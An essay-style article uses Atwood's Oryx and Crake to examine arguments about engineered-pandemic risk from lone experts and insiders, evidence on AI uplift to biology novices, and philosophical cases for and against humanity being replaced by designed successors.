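# Margaret Atwood's Oryx and Crake in arguments about engineered pandemics and designed successors

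## What happens in the novel

*Oryx and Crake* is a novel by the Canadian writer Margaret Atwood. McClelland & Stewart published it in Canada in 2003, Bloomsbury in Britain and Doubleday in the United States. It was shortlisted for the Man Booker Prize that year and the Orange Prize the next. Two sequels, *The Year of the Flood* (2009) and *MaddAddam* (2013), complete a trilogy. In the first book, a bioengineer called Crake destroys civilisation with a virus he made and leaves behind the Crakers, a humanlike species he designed to replace us. Readers have taken the novel as a warning about biorisk, the risk of large-scale harm from biological agents, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. They have also used it to test successionism, the view that it could be acceptable, or even good, for engineered successors to replace humanity. Both uses depend on details of the plot, including the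 ending.

The novel opens in the middle of events, goes back to explain them, then moves forward again, a structure Atwood (2004) compared to that of the *Iliad* in *'Oryx and Crake' Revisited*, a lecture at MIT. At the opening, a man who calls himself Snowman is sleeping in a tree, out of reach of the engineered animals that roam at night. He wears a bed sheet and lives on whatever tins he can find. He used to be called Jimmy. His new name comes from the Abominable Snowman, which may not exist and may be only half human, roughly how he feels about himself. As far as he knows, he is the last human being alive. The Crakers live nearby and treat him as a teacher, and he fends off their questions with myths about Crake and Oryx, the woman he loved.

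Both title characters are dead before the novel begins. Atwood told her MIT audience that she thought this a great advantage, because the reader sees them only through Jimmy's memories. But this also makes it hard to know what Crake was trying to do, because the only witness is Jimmy, his best friend, who missed every sign at the time and now goes over them hungry, feverish and guilty.

### The Compounds and the pleeblands

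Jimmy grows up in a near future in which biotechnology companies house their scientists and their families in walled Compounds. Outside are the pleeblands, the old cities, which are poor, crowded and full of disease. *Reasonably Insane* (Kroon, 2015) describes the CorpSeCorps (Corporation Security Corps), the private force that polices the border between them. It keeps the pleeblanders away from the companies' products and stops rival firms and hostile countries from seizing the scientists. Atwood said at MIT that government as we know it has more or less vanished in the book, and she likened the book's security forces to the mercenaries then working in Iraq. In *BioSci Fi*, the law professor Sherkow says that one of his first thoughts was "Where's the government?" He noticed that nothing sold in the novel seems to need prior approval, including meat from chickens grown without heads.

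Compound people seldom enter the pleeblands. Cooke (2006) notes in *Technics and the Human at Zero-Hour* that when they do, they get inoculations beforehand and wear nose filters. Crake later makes use of this custom.

Jimmy learns the worst about the companies only as a student, when Crake tells him what HelthWyzer has been doing. The medical firm, in whose Compound they both went to school, has been hiding new viruses in its vitamin supplements so that it can keep selling cures. Jimmy asks whether Crake is going paranoid. Crake admires the scheme and calls it "an elegant concept".

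### From school friend to head of Paradice

Crake, born Glenn, transfers to the HelthWyzer high school, where he is clever and hard to impress. He takes his new name from a player's alias in Extinctathon, an online quiz about extinct species. He and Jimmy spend their afternoons at the computer, watching executions and pornography. On a child pornography site they see a small girl whose look into the camera Jimmy remembers for the rest of his life. They also play Blood and Roses, a trading game that sets massacres against works of art and scientific discoveries. Dunning points out in *Margaret Atwood's Oryx and Crake* that the odds favour the Blood side and that the winner inherits a wasteland.

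Crake's father has already died in a fall from a motorway overpass, which everyone calls suicide. Crake's mother dies a month before he leaves school, of an infection that makes her froth. He describes her death to Jimmy as coolly as one might describe a slug under salt, and Jimmy takes the coolness for an act. Much later, according to the LitCharts study guide to *Oryx and Crake*, Jimmy comes to think that Crake infected her.

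Crake then goes to the rich Watson-Crick Institute to study bioengineering, while Jimmy, who is good with words but not numbers, goes to a crumbling arts college whose graduates mostly end up in advertising. When Jimmy visits, Crake tells him that somebody pushed Crake's father off the overpass because he had found out what HelthWyzer was doing with the vitamins. Crake thinks either his mother or the man he calls Uncle Pete informed on his father. He tells all this calmly, but during the same visit he screams in his sleep, and in the morning he says he never remembers his dreams.

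Some years later, Jimmy is miserable writing copy for a self-improvement company. Crake, now a star at the firm RejoovenEsense, appears at his door and proposes a night out in the pleeblands, after the usual injections. By morning Jimmy has a new job advertising a pill. The pill is the first product of Paradice, a secret project that Crake runs inside a sealed dome, with a vast budget and a staff he picked himself.

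The second product is the Crakers, whom Crake has built from altered human embryos. He passes them off to his employers as "floor models", samples of what parents might order in a child. Jimmy questions this, since few parents would pay for a child who will mate only in season and digest leaves by eating its own droppings. Crake replies that he has done the market research, and Jimmy lets it drop.

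Oryx works in the dome too. She teaches the Crakers which plants to eat, and she travels abroad to hand out the pill in brothels and sex clinics. Jimmy is sure she is the girl from the website, though Atwood never confirms it. Oryx is Crake's lover and soon becomes Jimmy's as well.

### The pill and the plague

Advertising for the pill, BlyssPluss, promises protection against every sexually transmitted disease, endless desire and a longer youth. Crake tells Jimmy that the pill also makes its users permanently sterile, which the advertising omits. Jimmy objects that people will not have agreed to this. Crake calls that a crude way of putting it, and Jimmy, who would like to try the pill himself, continues working on the campaign.

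Crake does not tell Jimmy that the BlyssPluss pill also carries a lethal virus. Oryx does not know either, though Crake has warned her never to take the pill herself. In Sherkow's account, the virus stays dormant long enough for the pill to sell all over the world before anyone falls ill. The deception works partly because Jimmy already knows a smaller, guilty secret about the pill and does not look for another.

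The outbreak begins one evening while Oryx is out getting a pizza. Jimmy, alone at the monitors, watches red patches spread across the maps. Cooke quotes the sequence of places reported as Taiwan, Bangkok, Saudi Arabia, Bombay, Paris, Berlin. Jimmy works out that the pills are the source. Crake arrives at the airlock with Oryx unconscious on his arm and says that he and Jimmy are both immune. LitCharts explains that the injection before the night out had given them immunity. Jimmy takes a gun and opens the door. Crake tells him "I'm counting on you" and cuts Oryx's throat, and Jimmy shoots him dead.

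Kroon reads this last scene as part of the plan, with Crake forcing his friend to execute him so that he will not be there to see the new world. Some details in the text support this reading. In the weeks before, Crake had asked Jimmy whether he would kill someone he loved to spare them pain, and had made him promise to look after the Crakers if anything happened. He had also said that if he died, Oryx would die too. Jimmy laughed at the time. After Crake's death, Jimmy waits in the dome for some weeks until the dying outside is over, then leads the Crakers down to the coast.

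### The ending and the other survivors

Back in the present, Snowman is running out of food. He walks to the ruins of the RejoovenEsense Compound for supplies and cuts his foot, which becomes infected. He sees smoke on the horizon and hears voices on a radio. When he limps home, the Crakers tell him that people like him have come by. He follows the smoke to a campfire, where he finds three strangers and watches them from hiding with a gun in his hands. He could greet them, shoot them or slip away. Sherkow points out that Crake's last request would probably require killing them if they are a danger to the Crakers. The novel ends before Snowman moves, with his thought "Time to go."

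*The Year of the Flood*, published six years later, covers the same period from the pleeblands, through two women who survive the plague because they happen to be shut away from it. Toby has barricaded herself inside a luxury spa, and Ren is locked in the isolation room of the sex club where she works. Both once belonged to God's Gardeners, a green religious sect that had long predicted a "Waterless Flood". Crake had been in touch with its members as a schoolboy. The strangers at the fire turn out to be Ren's friend Amanda and two violent convicts holding her captive. In *MaddAddam* the survivors set up camp, and they and the Crakers begin to build some kind of life together while the convicts stalk them.

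The number of people left in the world is unknown. Atwood told Maclean's, in *Margaret Atwood on plague, comic end times and human nature*, that the number who live through an epidemic is "always more than you figure", and that with the lines of communication down they can't find out about one another. Crake's project is usually called omnicide, the deliberate killing of all human beings. The word does not strictly fit, because he took care to protect Jimmy, and the sequels show that he missed many others.

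### Why Crake did it

Readers looking for Crake's motive usually start with his many complaints about people. In a conversation that Atwood read aloud at MIT, the student Crake blames a huge amount of human misery on badly matched hormones, which make people love those who cannot love them back. He proposes making mating seasonal and certain of success, so that nobody would ever want a person they could not have. Jimmy protests that this would turn us into hormone robots. Crake answers that we are hormone robots already, "only we're faulty ones". His argument supports redesigning people, but not killing the ones who exist.

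Crake's other main subject is scarcity. He tells Jimmy that he has seen the CorpSeCorps' confidential population figures, and that demand for resources outran supply long ago in the poorer regions and will very soon do so everywhere. Dunning connects this with Crake's theory of why people will not stop breeding. Human beings can imagine their own deaths, so in hard times they have children as a substitute for living on, just when they ought to have fewer. But Crake makes the speech about resources in defence of the sterilising pill. The pill would have solved the problem by reducing births, so the argument does not come close to justifying the virus.

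In a third passage, Crake tells Jimmy that if their civilisation collapsed, nobody could rebuild it. Miners have already taken the metals near the surface, and reaching the deeper ones requires machines that the collapse would have destroyed. A few survivors might still understand the old manuals, but they would have no tools and nobody to train. Crake says it takes only "the elimination of one generation", and then "it's game over forever". Richard, in a master's thesis on the trilogy, calls the remark true and central to all three books. What sounds like idle talk over a snack reads in retrospect as planning, because Crake would need to kill only enough people to stop knowledge from being passed on. The passage doesn't explain why anyone would want to do this.

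Atwood also suggests motives that Crake never admits to, most obviously revenge. *Tell my story* reads the novel as a revenge tragedy in dialogue with *Hamlet*. In both works, a father is murdered, the mother is implicated in the death and marries the killer, and the only son learns the secret. Crake's method also fits this motive. Kroon observes that he spreads his virus just as HelthWyzer spread its own, hidden inside a product that people buy for their health. But revenge is a poor explanation for killing on this scale, because few people wronged Crake's father, and most of those who die in the pleeblands were the company's victims too. In Sherkow's reading, Crake wants to rid the world of hatred and violence and get "a little revenge" along the way.

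Crake's killing of Oryx suggests jealousy, since he apparently knew about her and Jimmy. Dunning doubts this because Crake has shown no possessiveness before, would probably despise it in himself, and seems fond of Jimmy. Dunning instead reads Crake as a man who cannot bear love's hold over him and kills Oryx to assert his mastery over it. That is a plausible explanation of her death, but extending it to the deaths of several billion strangers requires accepting some psychoanalytic assumptions.

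Critics disagree about Crake's reasons. Kroon holds that he is rational and even justified by the standards of the society that made him. Dunning argues that Crake "simply cannot explain himself", because his philosophy has no terms for what drives him. Crake's choice of guardian is good evidence for Dunning's view, since he wanted a species free of myth and romantic longing but left it in the care of Jimmy, the most romantic storyteller he knew. Canadian Book Review Annual's review of *Oryx and Crake* says that his reasons are "never fully explained". Snowman cannot explain them either, despite their years of friendship. He wonders whether Crake was a lunatic or an honourable man who had followed his thoughts to the end, and then whether there was any difference.

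## Crake as a warning about the lone expert

Jimmy knew Crake for years and never saw the plague coming. Real attackers are also hard to predict. *Lone Wolf Bioterrorists and the Trajectory of Apocalyptic Narratives* (Levontin, Walton and colleagues, 2017) reviews the psychological research on terrorists who act alone and concludes that no theory reliably predicts which of them would turn to biological weapons. The usual argument for worrying about the lone expert, a trained person who could cause mass harm without the backing of a state or an organised group, therefore depends on how many people have the ability rather than on understanding anyone's motives.

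The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the argument in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Biology that once took a Nobel prize winner is within the reach of students a few years later. Ord thinks this is mostly good, but it also means that the number of people able to do great harm may grow thousands or millions of times larger. That makes it more likely to include one of the very rare people who are "so misanthropic as to try to cause this worldwide catastrophe". He put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes human extinction in the next century at one in 30, against one in 10,000 for natural pandemics. The gap is so wide because evolution does not select diseases for killing everyone, whereas a person might try to make one that does. He guessed that more of the one in 30 comes from omnicidal individuals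 and small groups than from states at war.

Ord was not discussing Atwood, but a reader might easily think of Crake, who has both the skill and the desire to cause a pandemic. His best friend works in the same building and suspects nothing.

### The arithmetic

Ord's argument amounts to a multiplication: the number of capable people, times the share of them with omnicidal aims, times the chance that such a person succeeds. Here is an example in which every number is invented. Suppose 10,000 people have the ability, one person in a million has omnicidal aims, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. The expected number of catastrophes is

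10,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 0.0001,

or one chance in 10,000 over whatever period the figures cover. Now suppose the technology spreads until ten million people have the ability, and nothing else changes. The pool should then contain about ten people with omnicidal aims, and the expected number of catastrophes rises to 0.1. Nobody has become more wicked or more skilful.

The assumption that "nothing else changes" is doubtful. People who join the pool late are the ones who needed the most help to get in, so they will probably succeed less often than the first 10,000. If each latecomer has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding instead of one in 100, together they add only about 0.0001 to the expected number. That brings it to about 0.0002, twice what it was at the start but far below 0.1. Much of the dispute between Ord and his critics is about how far the chance of success drops as the pool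 grows.

Crake intends to wipe out humanity, and he succeeds at least in ending civilisation. Atwood in effect sets both the share of capable people with omnicidal aims and their chance of success to one. The size of the pool of capable people then does not matter, because one is enough. This makes a good plot, but it gives no basis for estimating either number. The novel also leaves out the growth of that pool, which is the main point of Ord's argument. Atwood presents Crake as exceptional throughout, first as a star student at the richest sort of institute and then as a star employee.

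### Rogue scientists and amateurs

Levontin and colleagues sort fictional plagues by who starts them and with what means. In the oldest stories, the plague comes from God or nature. In John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids* (1951), governments and companies build the weapons. Later writers invented the very rich mastermind, such as the quadrillionaire in Cory Doctorow's "Chicken Little" (2010), who is legally part corporation and part state. Another group is rogue scientists, who misuse their access to a well-equipped laboratory. The last group works in makeshift laboratories. Some want to save the world, like Tommy, the high-school dropout in Greg Bear's *Quantico* (2005), who experiments in the family basement. Others want revenge, like the old man in Tim Downs's *Plague Maker* (2006), whose sister died at Hiroshima.

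Crake is in the rogue scientist group, next to the hero of James Tiptree Jr's "The Last Flight of Dr Ain" (1969), an eminent man at the end of his career. Levontin and colleagues treat the rogue scientist as a stage between the state weapons programme and the self-financed individual, who is the one that worries them. They consider it outdated to believe that only governments, powerful companies or geniuses have the resources for such an attack. In their view, characters like Tommy illustrate the threat well because they are minor and "easily substitutable", meaning that somebody else could have done the same. By that standard Crake is a poor illustration, because there might have been no plague if the second-best student at Watson-Crick had gone to work for RejoovenEsense in his place.

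They use the term "lone wolf" loosely. They define it as someone without an organisation's money or skills behind him, but also write of "Crake's lone wolf bioterrorism". Crake has both, and acts alone only in the sense that nobody shares his plan.

### What Crake gets from the company

RejoovenEsense pays for the sealed dome and everything in it because Crake has promised the company two very profitable products. He also depends on the specialists he hired, since building a new humanlike species and a new drug at the same time is far too much work for one person. When the pill is ready, the company's sales network distributes it around the world. The missing government that Sherkow noticed matters most here, because no regulator has to approve the pill. Inside the company, nobody seems keen to check on Crake, who is about to make it a fortune.

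If any one of these had been missing, the plan would probably have failed. If Crake had worked at Jimmy's crumbling college, he would have had the same mind and the same grievances but not the means to act on them at that scale.

Crake is an insider, someone who misuses the laboratory, staff or trust that an institution has given him. A defender of the lone-expert reading can answer that the company contributed nothing to his idea, and that one person was enough to use the whole institution for his own purpose. They might add that as equipment gets cheaper and software takes over skilled work, the next Crake might not need a company. That may be true, but it is a forecast about technology that the plot doesn't support, because Crake needs the company from beginning to end.

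The choice of reading matters because each calls for different precautions. A government guarding against a lone expert would try to limit access to dangerous knowledge and materials. But Crake had legitimate access to both, so stopping him would have required outside testing of the product, or a colleague with the authority to review his work and refuse to approve it.

Real laboratories also rely heavily on trust. *Unmet Expectations*, which surveyed life scientists at a large research institution, notes that international guidance expects scientists to follow the rules "in the absence of external supervision" and to act on their own where no rules exist yet. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that when Swiss scientists met to discuss misuse, participants from more than 30 academic institutes knew of only one with specific guidelines for responsible behaviour.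 They added that their strict safety measures against accidents also reduce much of the risk of misuse. Those measures would do little to stop a head of laboratory who wanted to cause harm.

### Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo

The nearest real case to Crake's also seems to have been the work of an insider. In 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* gives the toll as 22 infections and five deaths. After an investigation of almost a decade, the Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a government laboratory. Prosecutors never charged him, and he killed himself in 2008. Levontin and colleagues note that doubts remain about whether he did it and how far the pressure of the investigation contributed to his death. A panel of psychiatrists reported in 2011 that Ivins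 could hide his disturbed side from his closest colleagues. That sounds like Crake, but the panel was describing Ivins after his death, when the government had already declared him guilty.

If the Justice Department was right, an experienced scientist with access to dangerous material killed five people. Accounts of his motives mention personal grievances and a political agenda, not a desire to kill everyone.

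Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with several thousand members, is the example writers on biorisk most often give of a group that wanted to kill on a vast scale. It recruited people with advanced training in chemistry and biology. Its nerve agent attacks killed 22 people, by Ord's count, and injured thousands, but its attempt to make an anthrax weapon failed. Ord writes that the cult sought to destroy humanity, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, calls that claim false and finds it hard to understand why Ord repeats it.

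Millett and Snyder-Beattie take their figures from a 2015 risk assessment that listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many were hoaxes or threats, and only the anthrax letters killed anyone. Such attacks may be rare because hardly anybody wants to commit one, or because hardly anybody can. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours the second explanation and argues that plenty of people would be willing if the technology were widely available. If so, the record will become a worse guide to the risk as the technology spreads. But past attacks can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce much the same record.

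### Objections to the lone-expert argument

Thorstad accepts many of Ord's facts but denies that they support a risk estimate anywhere near one in 30. He argues that the existence of people who would like to end humanity does not show that biotechnology will soon enable them to do it. On this point, Ord asks in his book *The Precipice* what will happen when the number of capable people grows large enough to include a group like Aum. Thorstad replies that "questions are not arguments". He also cites Jefferson and colleagues (2014), who in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describe the idea that do-it-yourself biology will equip terrorists as one of the field's "myths". They expect any real attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios suggest.

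A reader commenting under Thorstad's post objected that Ord's estimate runs to 2100. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and nobody can have evidence about it yet. Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that he had held back "quite a lot" when writing about the worst possibilities, for fear of giving someone ideas, and he accepts that outsiders should not simply trust people who claim to know frightening things. His number therefore lacks adequate public support. It could still be right, and Thorstad's case that the risk is low rests mostly on his own earlier posts.

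Another criticism concerns how many things an attacker has to get right. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. A long chain reduces a weak actor's chance of success much more than a strong one's. To take invented numbers again, suppose a well-funded organisation has a 90% chance at each step and an amateur has 30%. Over ten steps, the organisation is about 59,000 times as likely to succeed, so it remains the likelier culprit even if amateurs outnumber such organisations 1,000 to one. Over two steps, it is only nine times as likely to succeed, so the culprit is far more likely to be an amateur. In the model, the culprit is probably someone powerful, but this can change quickly if technology removes steps.

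In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that finding out how a new organism would behave outside the laboratory is so hard that the other steps scarcely matter. Its behavior depends much more on the surroundings than on the organism, so nobody can calculate it from the design, and better AI would not help because the necessary data do not exist. Finding out would take long, expensive work that a lone individual could not afford. On this view, only a malicious actor with ample resources could cause a global catastrophe with a new agent, which rules out the disgruntled student.

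Montague's argument is theoretical. He begins by saying that empirical data are lacking, and his claim that this step is at least tens of thousands of times harder than earlier ones is a judgement, not a measurement. Even if he is right, Crake still meets the requirements, since he has the malice and access to someone else's budget. The objection weakens the example of Tommy in his basement much more.

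### The evidence on AI

AI could supply skills that an attacker lacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on this so far. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through a set of tasks without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned them either the ordinary internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. Specialists and practised forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

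So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The models in the trial are now well over a year old.

None of this reveals much about someone as skilled as Crake. A beginner often cannot tell that an AI model's answer is wrong, and does not know what to ask next. In one of the harder tasks, the models made frequent errors, and the participants using them asked for the right materials no more often than the others did. An expert would have noticed the errors and tried again. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why trained researchers have got more out of AI in other studies. Beginners also lack manual skill. In the Combating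 Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade learned through something like an apprenticeship, and says that having the recipe does not mean you can bake the soufflé. Crake already had that training, and might instead have wanted an AI system to replace the specialists he had to hire.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a similar distinction between two risk thresholds. The lower one covers cases like Tommy's. *CB Threat Models* explains that a model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons. The higher threshold, which is much closer to Crake's case, concerns new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the test for this threshold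 as whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised experts.

During 2026, Anthropic repeatedly placed its strongest models between the two thresholds. In *Claude Fable 5*, a safety report that also covers the model Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as reaching only the lower threshold. According to MCNAIR, the company also concluded, before releasing Mythos 5.1, that this model had not reached the higher one. But Anthropic is assessing its own products, and MCNAIR's review of the public evidence found that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May, several models earlier.

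Two other reports from the autumn of 2026 concern who might use such help. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, recounts Anthropic's disclosure of five cases in which users hid their country while asking Claude for help in enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding one's country is suspicious, but weak evidence of a wish to kill everyone. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, notes that scientists have now used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for several layers of defence before anyone builds a weapon this way. Those scientists were professionals, so their work is better evidence of what AI offers an expert than the trial on beginners is.

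Forecasts of the overall risk have not kept up with the models. An 80,000 Hours page that includes spending figures for 2026 still calls the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best available, although they were published by 2024. The tournament brought together 170 people, about half of them specialists and half superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term predictions. They estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports that the median superforecaster put it at 0.25% by 2030 and 4% by 2100, and the median specialist at 1.22% and 10.25%. The two groups were much further apart on human extinction, where Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual risk 140 times as high as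 the superforecasters' do. 80,000 Hours warns that the specialists already worked on catastrophic risks, and that there is little evidence anyone can forecast accurately over decades. The question about engineered pathogens also did not specify who would be responsible, so the answers cover states and laboratory accidents as well as anyone like Crake.

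## Whether the Crakers would be acceptable successors

Crake releases his virus to make room for the Crakers. Hardly anyone who writes about the novel defends the killing. It is harder to say whether the Crakers would be acceptable successors, because Atwood gave them some real advantages over us.

### How Crake designed them

Crake looked for the biological causes of human misery and tried to remove them one at a time. In *Bioethics and genetic engineering in Margaret Atwood's Oryx and Crake*, Škrovan (2024) lists most of the Crakers' resulting traits and argues that even the apparent handicaps have a purpose.

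| Trait | Trouble it is meant to remove |
|---|---|
| A gut like a rabbit's, able to digest leaves and grass | Hunger, and the need for farming |
| Skin that resists ultraviolet light, with an extra layer on the soles | Sunburn, and the need for clothes and shoes |
| A citrus smell that repels mosquitoes | Insect bites |
| Purring over wounds to heal them | The need for hospitals |
| A mating season, when parts of the body turn blue | Unrequited love, jealousy and sexual coercion |
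| Sudden death at thirty, without illness | Old age, the fear of it, and overpopulation |
| A brain without the circuits for hierarchy | Rank, domination and war |

Atwood, only half joking, praised some of these traits at MIT as proof that she is not against science. She said built-in sunblock would be good and mosquito repellent "a major plus". She liked the mating season best, because nobody would have to guess who was interested or suffer over someone who wasn't. Then she added, "They will never write Othello." Othello kills his wife out of jealousy, which a Craker would not understand.

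Some of the traits make life easier for the Crakers, while others, such as early death, mainly limit their effect on the planet. Škrovan thinks early death shows Crake's moral corruption most clearly. Crake defends it to Jimmy by arguing that people mind mortality only because they know about it, so a creature that doesn't foresee its death is as good as immortal. But a Craker who dies at thirty still loses the decades it might have enjoyed.

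Škrovan also objects that Crake blamed human intelligence for violence and so made the Crakers less intelligent, leaving them unable to govern themselves. This may underrate them. In a scene Atwood read at MIT, Snowman tells some Craker children that they will be "toast" if they keep asking questions, and they ask him what toast is. He realises he would have to explain bread, then flour, then electricity, and gives up. Their question is sensible, and they fail to understand him because everything he refers to no longer exists.

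### The case for replacing humanity

Successionists usually have artificial intelligence in mind, not a bioengineered species. Several compare the successors to children. The roboticist Hans Moravec calls future machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Kulveit 2025, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*). The computer scientist Richard Sutton says we guide our children without treating them as machines to be controlled, and that AI will be no different. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Sutton accepts that AI systems may "displace us from existence" but thinks we should not resist, because he considers the succession inevitable.

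Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 on the "worthy successor", his term for an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Sigal Samuel reports his speech in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella describes consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He says humanity carries it for now, and asks why we should stand in AI's way if AI could carry it much further and have experiences better than any we can imagine. In *Martin Rees*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, the cosmologist Martin Rees says we should step aside on the condition that the machines are conscious.

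The most careful argument for replacing humanity is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that we will be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait we like, including consciousness, and without our cruelty or decaying bodies. He points out that most people think it wrong to greatly harm future generations for a small gain to ourselves, as we do by warming the climate, even though our choices also affect which people will be born. Shiller sees no good way to accept that duty while denying that we should make the future much better when doing so requires little sacrifice. He argues that the land, energy and effort that keep human beings alive could support artificial creatures with far better lives, so once we can make them, we should arrange our own extinction.

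Shiller rules out force and suicide, and says people should remain free to have children. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do. He answers the objection that struggle and imperfection make a life worthwhile by saying that we could give artificial creatures those too.

His argument works only if we would lose little, which his opponents deny. It also supports the Crakers less than one might expect. Shiller's successors would be wise, good-humoured and "eternally healthy", and could write novels about self-doubt. The Crakers die at thirty, have no sense of humour and cannot read. They might suffer less than we do and use far fewer resources, but Shiller could reject them without changing his theory.

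### Replies to the successionists

Samuel replies to Faggella that value does not come from a cosmic viewpoint: "it's always value to someone. And we're valuable to us." This is a good reply to the idea that people should give way because the universe would contain more bliss. But the successors would be someone too, and if they lived well, their world would be valuable to them. Her point justifies people in caring about their own survival, but it does not show that their interests must always come first. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) notes in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that if moral standing depends on sentience, the interests of future AI systems might outweigh ours.

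Kulveit asks instead why successionism spreads. People who build AI have usually heard that it might be disastrous, and they also want to be the heroes of their own lives. Expecting machines to make one's talents obsolete is painful too. A theory in which our replacement is good, or at least inevitable, relieves this discomfort, so it can spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit thinks the theory is false and dangerous, but he sets that question aside for most of the essay. A commenter objected that one could write nearly the same essay about the AI safety movement, and that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. The objection is fair. A belief's being comforting is a reason to check it carefully, but it may still be true.

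Neither the successionists nor these critics appear to cite *Oryx and Crake*, but Crake often does what Kulveit calls "devaluing humanity", dwelling on our faults until our replacement no longer seems sad. One of Kulveit's examples is Faggella's remark that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Crake calls people faulty hormone robots with monkey brains. When Jimmy says that art is all that remains of a dead civilisation, Crake answers that archaeologists are just as interested in gnawed bones and old bricks. He compares the artist to a small male frog that calls from an empty drainpipe to sound bigger to the females. Losing *Othello* would not matter if art were only a way of attracting mates, but even if art began that way, we cannot infer from its origin what it is worth to people now.

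Crake also fits a pattern from a book by the critic Adam Kirsch, which The New Atlantis reviews in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*. Kirsch sees radical environmentalists and transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond human limits, converging in a "revolt against humanity". Crake combines the two by complaining about the planet like an environmentalist and redesigning the species like a transhumanist. The psychology Kulveit describes fits Crake less well, because he never seems to need reassurance that he is the hero, although he does scream in his sleep.

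### The same Crakers without the plague

Atwood's plot combines three questions: whether the Crakers' lives are good, whether the end of humanity is itself a loss, and whether anyone may impose it. The plague is so monstrous that the first two are hard to think about, but changing the story can separate the three questions.

Suppose Crake shows the Crakers to the public and kills nobody. After long discussion, people everywhere freely decide to have no more children. They live out their lives in comfort, and the Crakers inherit the Earth. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a voluntary decline of this kind taking about 120 years.

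Shiller also allows a slower version, in which each generation is much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, the population would halve each generation. Torres gives a range of 150 to 40,000 for the smallest population that could sustain itself. Starting from eight billion, the population would fall below 40,000 after 18 generations and below 150 after 26. At 30 years a generation, the decline would take between 540 and 780 years.

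The variant removes the killing, the deception and the lack of consent. Removing all three matters because a painless replacement can still be imposed. If Crake's pill in *Oryx and Crake* had only sterilised people, it would have killed nobody, but it would still have taken a decision from them that was theirs to make. *why i am not a successionist* gives a similar example, in which chimps raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and morally good, "peacefully sterilized the chimps" and took over the planet. The llamas may deserve the planet as much as anyone, but the chimps never agreed to give it up.

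The Crakers' happiness also could not make up for the deaths in the original plot. Peter Singer has argued that killing an animal that is not self-conscious can be offset by creating another, but that persons are not replaceable in this way. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, finds the theory of preferences behind the claim about persons untenable. If he is right, Singer's conclusion needs a different defence, but that is no reason to think that persons are replaceable.

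Some objections apply even to the voluntary version, including one about the last people alive. Shiller says they need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial progeny for company. But the Crakers would be poor company. Atwood told her MIT audience that they don't understand Snowman at all, and that he finds them boring. They also could not run a hospital for the last people as they aged, though they could purr over injuries such as a broken hip.

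Getting everyone to agree would also be very hard. If one person in 10,000 refused, 800,000 people would remain, far more than enough to carry on the species. A decline that respected everyone's choice would therefore probably end with a small human population living beside the Crakers. Replacing humans entirely would mean overriding those who refused, which would raise the question of force again.

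Kulveit adds that people alive today have no right to make this decision for all the generations who might have followed. The slow version partly meets this objection because each generation could change its mind until very late, whereas in the quick version one generation decides for good. Kulveit also warns that we don't yet understand consciousness or value well enough to know what we would be destroying. This warning applies however gentle the method is.

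### Three views of extinction

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it causes suffering or cuts lives short. People disagree about whether the condition also matters morally.

On equivalence views, which Torres broadly shares, human extinction is bad only because of the harm involved in bringing it about. Crake's plague is then about as bad as an event can be, because of what it does to the people who die in it. Extinction would not be bad at all if it happened because enough people chose not to have children, provided that the choice really was free and the process painless.

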